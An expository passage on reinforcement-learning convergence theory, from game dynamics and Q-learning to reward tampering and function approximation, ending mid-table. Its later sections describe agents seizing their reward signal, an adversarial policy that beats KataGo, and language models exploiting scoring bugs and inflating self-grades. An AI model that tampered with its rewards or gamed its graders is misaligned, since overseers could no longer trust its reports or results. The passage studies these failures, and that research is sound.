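An agent that reacts to its opponent's whole history should be harder to destabilize. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player counts the opponent's past actions and plays the best response to their frequencies. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, these frequencies converge to an equilibrium.

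Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to converge in other games. In a common form of his game, two players each pick 1, 2 or 3. The first player gets 1 if the numbers are equal. The second gets 1 if its number is the next one up, with 1 following 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players pick each number a third of the time, but fictitious play cycles through six pairs: (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3), (3,1). A player switches only once the other's recent choices outweigh all the earlier ones, so each pair is repeated for longer than the one before it. Eventually each run is about 1.47 times as long as the last and each full cycle about ten times as long, so the frequencies never settle.

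This doesn't hurt the players, because one or the other gets 1 in every round, whereas at the equilibrium they get 2/3 between them. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reports a similar result for variants of a three-player game by Jordan, where payoffs can be much higher on the cycle than at the equilibrium.

### When correct Q-values are not enough

Nash-Q, which Hu and Wellman introduced in 1998, replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with the value of an equilibrium of a one-round game. The payoffs of that game are the Q-values in the next state. In *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005) could cite only experimental evidence that Nash-Q converges in general games.

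In the same year, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that the approach has a deeper problem. In their example, γ is 0.75 and only one player has a choice in each state:

| State | Choice | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
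| 2 | Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 1 always sends, player 2 does better to send (5.1 against 4). Player 1 then does better to keep, so player 2 does better to keep too, which makes sending better for player 1 again. In the only equilibrium with fixed policies, both players choose randomly. Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

At that equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to the player who chooses. In an MDP, either action would then be optimal. Here the exact probabilities matter because they keep the other player indifferent, and the Q-values don't contain them. Suppose we raise player 2's reward from 0 to 0.25 both when player 1 keeps and when player 2 sends. Every equilibrium Q-value stays the same, but player 1 must now send with probability 1/2. So no method that computes its policy from the Q-values alone can find the equilibrium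 in both games.

Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that value iteration starting from all-zero values never reaches the equilibrium values of the original game, whichever equilibrium rule it uses for the one-round games. With one common rule, it ends in a repeating sequence of policies. If the players follow that sequence in sync, neither can gain by deviating, so the sequence is a different kind of equilibrium, called a cyclic equilibrium. In 26 percent of random games with 10 states and three actions per player, none of the tested rules reached fixed policies. One rule found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99 percent of the random games.

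### Can any learning rule always reach an equilibrium?

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) attributed the failure to missing information. They call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current policies, but not on the other players' payoffs. They proved that for every smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule, there is a game whose only Nash equilibrium is not stable under that rule, so the players may not converge to it.

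One of their proofs uses Jordan's game, in which three players each pick one of two actions. Player 1 gets 1 for differing from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1. At the only equilibrium, everyone picks each action half the time. Suppose player 1 instead picks one action 52 percent of the time, while the others stay at half. This position is the only equilibrium of a new game in which player 3 gets about 1.08 instead of 1 for one kind of mismatch. A rule that converges in the new game must leave player 1 at rest there. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest at this position in the original game.

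Player 1 therefore never corrects its own deviation directly, and by the same argument neither do the other players. In the linear approximation around the equilibrium, the growth rates of deviations then add up to 0, so they can't all be negative, as stability would require.

Independent Q-learners have even less information, since they don't observe each other's policies. The theorem doesn't cover them directly, because they store memory in their tables and learn from random samples. Hart and Mas-Colell also list exceptions, since uncoupled rules can reach Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and, in any game, correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the players.

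In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) describe a game in which no learning rule can meet three conditions, even if it uses every player's payoffs. The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. The rule must vary continuously with the policies, it must leave every equilibrium where it is, and there must be a continuous measure of progress that is constant along the loop and falls everywhere else. A rule that met all three conditions would shrink the space of policies, which has no hole, onto a loop, which has one. This is impossible for the same reason that a disk can't be shrunk onto its rim without tearing.

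The game depends on exact coincidences among its payoffs, and the theorem doesn't cover rules that use randomness. A rule that jumps to random policies will eventually come near an equilibrium, though this can take exponentially long. Milionis and colleagues extended the result to approximate equilibria in games without such coincidences, but only for rules that also stay put at every approximate equilibrium. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), put the tolerance for an approximate equilibrium at up to about 0.09 for payoffs between 0 and 1.

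In games without coincidences in their payoffs, one rule that reaches an exact equilibrium is to pick an equilibrium and move straight toward it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that computing even one step of this rule is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that no rule with efficiently computable steps converges in every game unless there is an efficient algorithm for finding Nash equilibria, which most researchers doubt. They prove this for two families of rules and leave the full conjecture open.

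Although learning agents fail to converge in some games, they can converge in most games that have an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), when there are enough players, a simple rule reaches such an equilibrium in all but an exponentially small share of these games.

### Games in which convergence is provable

For two-player zero-sum Markov games, Littman's minimax-Q (1994) removes the opponent's current policy from the operator. It stores an entry Q(s,a,b) for every pair of actions and replaces the maximum in the Q-learning sample with the best average the agent can guarantee in the next state:

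val Q(s′) = max_π min_b Σₐ π(a) Q(s′,a,b)

Like the maximum, val Q changes by at most d if no entry of Q changes by more than d. So the operator is again a contraction, and the opponent can keep learning without moving its fixed point. The agent has to observe the opponent's actions, and the two must try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often.

This guarantee also doesn't ensure the best response to a particular opponent. In matching pennies, the minimax policy earns 0 on average against an opponent who always shows heads, while a best response earns 1.

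If all agents receive the same reward, a table over joint actions turns the game into an MDP with a single decision-maker, and the classical proof applies. The table grows quickly with the number of agents, and five agents with four actions each need 1,024 entries per state. The agents must also break ties the same way. If two agents get a reward of 1 when both go left or both go right, and 0 otherwise, they can still choose opposite sides even when their shared table is correct.

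*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved convergence for agents that see only the state and their own actions and rewards. Each agent keeps Q-values for its own actions and a separate estimate of each state's value, which it updates more slowly. Because the state values change slowly, the agents repeatedly face almost the same one-round zero-sum game, and Boltzmann exploration lets them settle on its equilibrium. Each agent divides the step size for an action by the probability of choosing that action, so that all its Q-values are updated at the same average rate.

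One tested schedule uses a faster step of 1/c^0.9 and a slower step of 1/c at the cth visit to a state. After a million visits, the faster step is still only four times the slower one. If suitable actions can lead from any state to any other and the temperature stays positive, the value estimates end up near their equilibrium values with probability 1. They converge to those values exactly if the temperature falls to 0 slowly enough and every state remains reachable whatever the agents do. The theorem's guarantee about behavior applies to a weighted average of each agent's past policies.

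Unlike minimax-Q, this method also learns a best response to an opponent whose policy converges. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) still listed the method's rate as unknown.

### Self-play

In self-play, a single program controls both sides and learns from the games. If the players take turns and one's gain is the other's loss, a single table can hold the values for whoever is about to move. The sample becomes

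r − γ max_b Q(s′,b)

because the opponent moves next. The minus sign doesn't change the distance between two tables, so the operator is a contraction, and tabular self-play converges under the usual conditions. If every game is certain to end, it also converges at γ = 1.

Learning can still cycle in games where players move simultaneously. A program that trains only to beat its latest version in rock-paper-scissors goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Averaged over the cycle, it plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium strategy.

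In zero-sum games, the players' average policies often come closer to an equilibrium than their current policies do. Suppose each player's average payoff per round is within δ of what its best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual play. If player 1 averages v, player 2 averages −v. Then no action earns player 1 more than v + δ against player 2's average policy, and none earns player 2 more than −v + δ against player 1's. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2δ by deviating from the pair of average policies, so the pair is close to an equilibrium when δ is small. This argument applies only to the averages, and the 2022 paper by Milionis and colleagues lists cases where current play cycles, diverges or becomes chaotic while the average converges.

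Some newer methods stabilize play by pulling the current policy toward a reference policy. *GARIP* (2026) uses a running average of past policies as the reference, and tests each trained program by freezing it and training new opponents against it. A moving reference helped in games where plain self-play cycled. In a board game where plain self-play didn't cycle, it produced the program that was hardest to exploit, and new opponents won only 25 percent of games against it.

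In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of test on KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines a neural network trained by self-play with a search over future moves. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of the program, using less than 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. Although the adversary loses to amateurs, it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

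KataGo's policy was therefore far from an equilibrium, since no opponent could exploit an equilibrium policy. That doesn't prove that its training cycled. Players take turns in Go, so the tabular theorem would apply if the program used a table and tried every move in every position. But Go has around 10^172 positions, and self-play visits a tiny, biased selection of them.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses, and new adversaries beat them all:

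- KataGo's developer added ring positions to its self-play training. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary, but further training brought the adversary's win rate back to 92 percent.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense produced a program that beat all but the last of the adversaries from those rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's compute, won 81 percent of games at a moderate search setting.
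- A program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, also fell to ring attacks.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against its own style may never explore the positions that would expose its errors.

People can use the attack too. On a livestream in August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that deliberately messy, weak-looking play now beats the strongest Go programs, even when the program gets a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He was not reporting a formal match.

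A month earlier, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo had beaten KataGo 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). That match is weaker evidence of exploitability because Shin received a two-stone handicap, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin won the second game by playing solidly and protecting his initial lead.

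## What do the proofs say if an agent can alter its own reward signal?

An agent can change its own rewards by interfering with the sensor, program or person that produces them. The two-room example can represent such an agent. In room A, the reward signal is intact, and working on the intended task gives a reward of 1 per step. Going through the door represents seizing the signal, which takes one step without reward. In room B, the seized signal gives a reward of R per step forever, although the agent no longer does the task.

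Tampering at once is worth γR/(1 − γ) and working forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), so tampering is optimal when

R > 1/γ

At γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 1.11. If R is 2, tampering is worth 18 and working forever is worth 10. In the proofs, rewards are only numbers, so under the usual assumptions Q-learning converges to a table whose greedy policy is to tamper.

An agent that controls its reward signal could set it far higher than 2. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning, includes a grid in which one tile lets the agent replace every reward with a number of about 10^16. At γ = 0.9, a signal that large would be worth almost 350 steps of preparation without reward. If the signal can never exceed 1, the agent gains nothing by tampering when its task already gives a reward of 1.

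Overseers can also change the result by correcting the rewards used to update the table. Suppose they detect the seized signal on a random share of the steps in room B and enter a reward of 0 for those steps. With R = 2, working becomes the better choice once they catch more than 44 percent of the steps in room B.

### Which kinds of tampering does the theorem cover?

The theorem applies to the two-room example because the state records the tampering. The reward is always 1 while the signal is intact and R once the agent has seized it, so the rewards are stationary even though the agent alters its own signal. The theorem still requires infinite visitation. Since room B has no exit, someone must restore the signal again and again, and the updates must include the seized rewards each time.

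If the state doesn't record the tampering, the rewards are no longer Markov and the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the agent sees only one state, in which it can work or tamper. Tampering gives a reward of 0 and raises the reward for work from 1 to 2. After each step of work, there is a 10 percent chance that someone repairs the signal. If the agent tampers on a fifth of its steps, its Q-values converge to 17.1 for work and 15.4 for tampering, so the greedy policy always chooses work. Starting with the signal intact, that policy has a value of 10, while tampering once and then working would have a value of 13.7.

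A larger tampered reward wouldn't change the ranking of the two actions. Both lead to the same visible state, so Q-learning gives them the same discounted future value, and work also earns its own reward. If tampering also changed what the agent sees next, its Q-value could be higher or lower than that of work, depending on the behavior policy.

Some tampering may be possible only once, for example because nobody can restore the signal afterwards. The door's entry then gets a single update, so a table that starts at zero can go on ranking work above the door after the agent has gone through it, as in the earlier example without restarts. The theorem doesn't predict deliberate tampering here. Value iteration with a correct model needs no trials, however, so its policy still goes through the door at the first opportunity. Deliberate tampering could also arise if developers train one table on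 the experience of many copies of the agent, each of which can tamper once, because the shared table can then get as many samples of the door as it needs.

An agent might also be able to alter its learning algorithm by changing its table, its step size or whether it goes on learning. The theorem takes the update rule as given, so such actions lie outside the MDP. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0, leaves the agent in room A and writes 1,000 into the table entry for that action in room A. Once a greedy agent has tried it, the agent repeats it forever and gets no reward, although working would be worth 10. Another action might set all later step sizes to 0, which would freeze the table whether or not it was accurate. Adding the table's contents to the state doesn't bring these cases under the theorem, because the entries can take infinitely many values and the theorem requires finitely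 many states.

If the state records the tampering and the usual assumptions hold, the table converges to Q* with probability 1, and its greedy policy tampers wherever tampering has the highest Q-value. The theorem predicts tampering only for an agent that keeps trying it. An agent that starts with a table of zeros and never tries the door keeps working, however large R is.

### True rewards and observed rewards

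Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define a corrupt-reward MDP, which gives each state a true reward and a corruption function C:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

In the tampering version of the two rooms, room B has a true reward of 0 and an observed reward of R. The agent sees only observed rewards, and these form an ordinary MDP. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that tabular Q-learning converges to the agent that maximizes observed reward. Their claim is slightly loose because that agent maximizes total undiscounted reward, while Q-learning finds the best policy for a given γ.

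Their impossibility result concerns an agent that knows nothing about how observed and true rewards are related. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent observes 0.5 in room A and 1 in room B. Both observations may be correct, or the signal in room B may be inverted, so that the true reward there is 0. The agent's experience is the same in both cases, so it must behave the same way in both. If it always goes to B, it loses 0.5 per step when the signal is inverted, and if it always stays in A, it loses 0.5 per step when the signal is correct. Choosing at random reduces the expected loss to 0.25 per step in each case.

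The general proof pairs every world with another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the corruption function keeps the observed reward the same. It follows that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret, measured in true reward, below half of the worst regret any agent could have. A designer who knows something about the corruption can do better.

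Knowing a little about the environment may not be enough to prevent large losses, however. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of environments in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move to any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still lose almost all the true reward it could have earned. So can an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, because its observations don't reveal which states are corrupt. With 10 states that might be corrupt, both agents can lose 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

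One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state, for example from a person who evaluates a description of the first state. If at most q states distort such reports, and the agent can get reports about each state from more than 2q others, a majority vote gives the true reward. This works only if corruption is limited to a few states. If an agent can seize its whole reward channel, every state has a version in which the channel has been seized, so half of all states are corrupt and accurate reports may not form a majority. A state known to be safe would still help, provided the agent can return to it. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's actions change the corruption function.

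In a second remedy, quantilization, the agent gives up some observed reward. It explores, then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there. If only 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 0.06 per step. This guarantee requires high-reward states to far outnumber corrupt ones.

### A gridworld with one corrupt tile

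Everitt and colleagues tested these agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were also one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles paid 0.1. The discount factor was 0.9, and the Q-learning agent took a random action with probability 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average reward per step:

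| Agent | Observed reward, 1 goal | True reward, 1 goal | True reward, 2 goals | True reward, 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, Boltzmann exploration | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The ε-greedy agent spent almost all of its time on the corrupt tile. With one goal tile, its true reward was 0.009, about what it would get from random steps onto neighboring empty tiles. The theorem leads us to expect this when the state records the corruption, as the agent's coordinates do here. But the corruption was a fixed feature of the grid, so the experiment didn't test an agent that changes its own reward process.

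The quantilizer did better on true reward, but its results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile, it should choose at random between that tile and the corrupt one and average about 0.45. At δ = 0.8 it got only 0.049, and the paper doesn't explain why. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this grid, because most of the grid's tiles have low rewards.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

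Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for agent designs that gain nothing by tampering. They draw causal diagrams with arrows from the agent's actions to the states, the reward function and the rewards. The agent may have an incentive to change the reward function if a path runs from an action through that function to a later reward, and has no such incentive if there is no such path. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

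To remove the path, they propose current-reward-function optimization, which they trace to Schmidhuber's 2007 work. A standard agent rates each future state by the reward function that will be in force when it gets there, whereas a current-reward-function agent rates all future states by the function in force now. In room A, the current function gives 1 for work and 0 for room B, where the agent no longer does the task. Going through the door is then worth 0 and working is worth 10, however much reward the seized signal would give.

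Such an agent may still favor or avoid changes to its reward function, because they affect what it will do later. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks until the agent passes a user, who corrects the function. The agent can also alter the function by stepping on certain tiles.

- A standard agent alters the function so that both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both.
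- A current-reward-function agent that plans for its own later changes avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks.
- A current-reward-function agent that plans as if its present function would guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid correction. It passes the user and gathers diamonds.

The paper cites earlier analyses of interrupted agents to suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes, whereas some variants of SARSA may take them into account. But ignoring later changes doesn't prevent tampering if the agent learns from the rewards it receives, as ordinary Q-learning does. That is why it learns to take the door. To follow the proposal, the program would have to compute every reward from a copy of the original function. The classical theorem would then apply to those rewards, but only if the agent could not reach the copy, the table or the update rule.

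The proposal also assumes that the reward function depends only on states and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function and treat the agent accordingly, the agent may gain by changing it. For agents that plan for later changes to themselves, the function must also contain no information about how the environment works.

Even when these assumptions hold, an agent can feed false input to an unchanged reward function. If going through the door means covering a camera with a picture of finished work, the current function may assign room B a high reward. Everitt and colleagues treat this tampering with the function's input as a separate problem. One solution they discuss is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera images. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly, and the beliefs must track progress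 on the task.

### When the agent learns what to be rewarded for

Designers may let an agent learn its reward function from people while it acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 if "banker" is the right answer, and becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1 if "doctor" is. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

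A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate functions weighted by how likely the agent is to learn each one. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent only discovers them, as when it can ask either of two parents what to pursue and they always agree. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains from the switch, because it can then earn the reward by losing on purpose,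 which is easier than winning.

An agent may accept a guaranteed loss in order to rig its reward. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both the banker and the doctor reward functions, the child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1. Asking the father would have been better under both functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its reward functions leads the agent to make such a sacrifice.

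In a tabular test, the Q-learning agent's state included its current beliefs about its reward function, so the rewards were Markov. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. While undecided, it counted half of the banker's reward, so going straight for the money earned it 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own count, but −0.1 by the correct reward function.

The proposed remedy is to use the reward function that the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. In the test, the default was to ask the mother. The agent could predict her answer, so it went straight for the doctor's stethoscope and got 0.9. The remedy requires a suitable default policy and accurate predictions of what would have happened under it. It also conflicts with later correction, because a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues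 note. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent using this remedy may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy.

### Tampering by trained networks

An agent that can tamper with its reward may end up far from the optimal policy if it uses a neural network instead of a table. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained networks to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents were also rewarded for relieving artificial needs that grew over time, and some had an action that reset these needs directly. The relief available in an episode added up to at most 0.75, so resets could not earn unlimited reward. On every layout Metoyer checked, reaching the goal earned more reward than any policy that failed to reach it, and the best solution found reset the needs once or twice on the way.

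With the reset action, only 2 of 80 training runs on the main task learned to solve it, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The networks' choices stayed close to random rather than settling into constant tampering, and in two of the four settings they used the reset less often than chance. In one of these settings, a penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough for all 20 runs to succeed.

Language models have interfered with their grading outside such toy environments. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so METR concluded that they understood what users wanted. METR tested models that were already trained, so the incidents don't show which rewards produced the behavior. *A model that cheats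 on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a more recent report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) comes closer to the theorem's setting, because the models' own grades served as their training reward. The models learned to inflate their grades while their accuracy stayed low, and separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation. One of the paper's conditions for training to favor tampering is that tampering remains available round after round, much as the Q-learning theorem requires the agent to keep trying the tampering action.

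## What remains of the guarantees when a neural network replaces the table?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^5000 possible states that are 1,000 tokens long. No computer can store a table of that size, and no training run can visit more than a tiny fraction of the states, let alone visit all of them infinitely often. The learner therefore has to generalize, using what it learned in some states to rate others.

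A neural network computes every value from a much smaller set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Each weight affects many values, so correcting one value changes others. The tabular proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each update leaves every other entry unchanged.

### When sharing is harmless and when it isn't

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, proved that a sampled form of value iteration still converges if the program sorts states into groups and the states in each group share one stored value. If the optimal values within a group differ by at most e, the stored values end up within e/(1 − γ) of V*. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy tried this on Tetris, which has about 10^61 states. Describing each state only by the height of the wall and the number of holes in it leaves at most 4,221 groups. They used a discount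 factor of 0.9999, which makes the error bound 10,000e.

Other kinds of sharing can make the values diverge. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's counterexample, state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to itself, and all rewards are 0. The program stores a single weight w and estimates the value of state 1 as w and of state 2 as 2w. Both estimates are correct when w is 0.

A Bellman update assigns 2γw to both states. The program can't store two equal values unless both are 0, so it chooses the new w that minimizes the squared error

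(new w − 2γw)² + (2 × new w − 2γw)²

The minimum is at new w = (6γ/5)w. Unless w starts at 0, it grows without limit whenever γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.9, each sweep multiplies w by 1.08, so w grows about 2,200-fold in 100 sweeps. The first sweep from w = 1 goes like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| After the Bellman update | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.48 |
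| After the fit | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 5.83 |

The Bellman update reduces the largest error but raises the squared error. The fit does the reverse, and both errors grow over the whole sweep.

Learning from samples has the same problem. At γ = 0.9, an update in state 1 multiplies w by 1 + 0.8α, because raising w raises the target 1.8 times as much. An update in state 2 multiplies w by 1 − 0.4α. With a small step size, w therefore grows when more than a third of the updates are in state 1. An agent that lets the process run leaves state 1 after one step and stays in state 2, so w shrinks to 0.

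Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, studied learning the values of a fixed policy with a linear approximation, which estimates each state's value as a weighted sum of its features. They proved that learning converges if the program samples states as often as the policy visits them in the long run, and showed that it can diverge otherwise. Q-learning is off-policy, so its samples may not match the proportions in which the greedy policy visits states. This mismatch doesn't prevent convergence with a table, but it can cause divergence when states share weights.

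The best-known example of such divergence is Baird's counterexample from 1995, which has seven states and eight weights. According to *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023), researchers first used it to show that TD(0), a basic method for learning a policy's values from samples, can diverge. Later gradient-based methods converge on it, but very slowly.

### Linear Q-learning stays bounded but may not find Q*

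Linear Q-learning estimates the value of each state-action pair as a weighted sum of features. For about three decades, researchers did not know whether it could be kept stable. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, proved that the weights stay bounded if the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, explores a little, and uses a form of Boltzmann exploration whose temperature rises as the weights grow. Liu and colleagues proved a convergence rate for a similar policy, under which the average squared size of the weights falls to a fixed level, but more training need not reduce it further. Neither result establishes that the greedy policy performs well.

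Wherever linear Q-learning settles, its average update must be 0. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, show that under a fixed behavior policy there may be no such point. For example, suppose one state has two actions that both pay 1 and lead back to it, so both are worth 10 at γ = 0.9. The program rates them at w and 2w. If the agent chooses each action half the time, the average update for positive w is proportional to

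½ × (1 + 1.8w − w) + ½ × 2 × (1 + 1.8w − 2w) = 1.5 + 0.2w

This is always positive. The average update is also positive when w is negative or 0, so w grows forever. If the agent instead takes the higher-rated action 95 percent of the time, the average update becomes 1.95 − 0.34w, and w settles at about 5.7. The higher-rated action then has a value of 11.5, which is not far off. (The paper's proposition prints the sign conditions for "no solution" and "two solutions" the wrong way round, but its numerical example agrees with this calculation.)

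Near-greedy training ensures that a solution exists, but there may be more than one. Mehta and Meyn constructed an MDP with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75 in which the weights can represent Q* exactly. They ran near-greedy Q-learning 500 times from a chosen starting point. About half of the runs approached Q*, and the rest approached a second stable solution. They had picked the starting point to make both outcomes common. From one of the states, the policy for the second solution has an expected cost of about 6.6, compared with 2.9 for the optimal policy.

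The second solution is accurate for the actions that its own policy takes. But it estimates the cost of the better action in that state at about 8.6, while taking that action once and then returning to the policy would cost only 5.1. In a table, even rare trials would eventually correct that action's entry, but here the samples from frequent actions largely determine the two shared weights. Training on purely random actions finds Q* in this MDP, although a fixed random policy caused the divergence in the one-state example. Mehta and Meyn suggest running the algorithm several times and keeping the best policy.

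These results cover only linear approximation. Liu and colleagues list convergence proofs for neural networks, but each proof either applies to a modified algorithm or assumes that the behavior policy is already close to optimal in some sense.

### Language models learn by another method

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model generates an answer, a program scores it, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check, such as a unit test. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to the same problem and compares each score with the group's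 average.

If a policy has a separate parameter θ(s,a) for each pair and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^θ(s,a), the gradient update is

new θ(s,a) = θ(s,a) + η × d(s) π(a | s) (Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)) / (1 − γ)

where η is the step size and d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in s. The formula contains the Q-values of the current policy but no maximum over actions. It doesn't apply the Bellman operator of Q-learning, so the contraction proof and the Q-learning theorem say nothing about it.

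The factor π(a | s) makes learning slow when the best action is rare. Suppose each episode is a single choice between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and η is 1. If the better action starts with a probability of 10 percent, eight updates raise it above 50 percent. If it starts at one in a million, this takes about 500,000 updates, even with exact gradients. An agent that estimates gradients from samples would also need a million tries, on average, to see the better action once.

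### What policy-gradient theorems assume

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the update above reaches optimal values in a finite MDP. Their theorem assumes exact gradients, a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, and a starting distribution that gives every state positive probability, and it gives no convergence rate. They left open whether the condition on starting states is necessary, but showed why it matters with a chain of states that has a reward only at the far end. Suppose the policy is represented in a closely related way, the chain has about 1,000 states, the agent always starts at the near end, and it chooses the correct action less than a quarter of the time in every state. The gradient is then smaller than 10^−119, although the policy's value is at least 125 below the optimum. A tiny gradient can therefore mean either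 that the policy is nearly optimal or that it hardly ever reaches the reward.

Even with good coverage of starting states, convergence can be extremely slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built MDPs with at most three actions per state in which the number of updates is at least of order

(1/η) × |S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

for some constant c, where |S| is the number of states. The agent starts in every state with equal probability, begins with a uniformly random policy and has exact gradients. The main states form a chain, and each takes roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places earlier. Leaving out constants, if one state needs 1,000 updates, the state ten places later needs more than 10^22.

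The natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update, avoids this problem. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it comes within ε of the optimal value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2,000 updates. This theorem also assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for each state-action pair.

With shared weights, policy-gradient methods can settle on the wrong action. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, consider four actions that pay 9, 8, 7 and 6, with two weights, u and v, that determine their scores. The policy favors actions with higher scores:

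| Reward | Score, version 1 | Score, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −2v | −2v |
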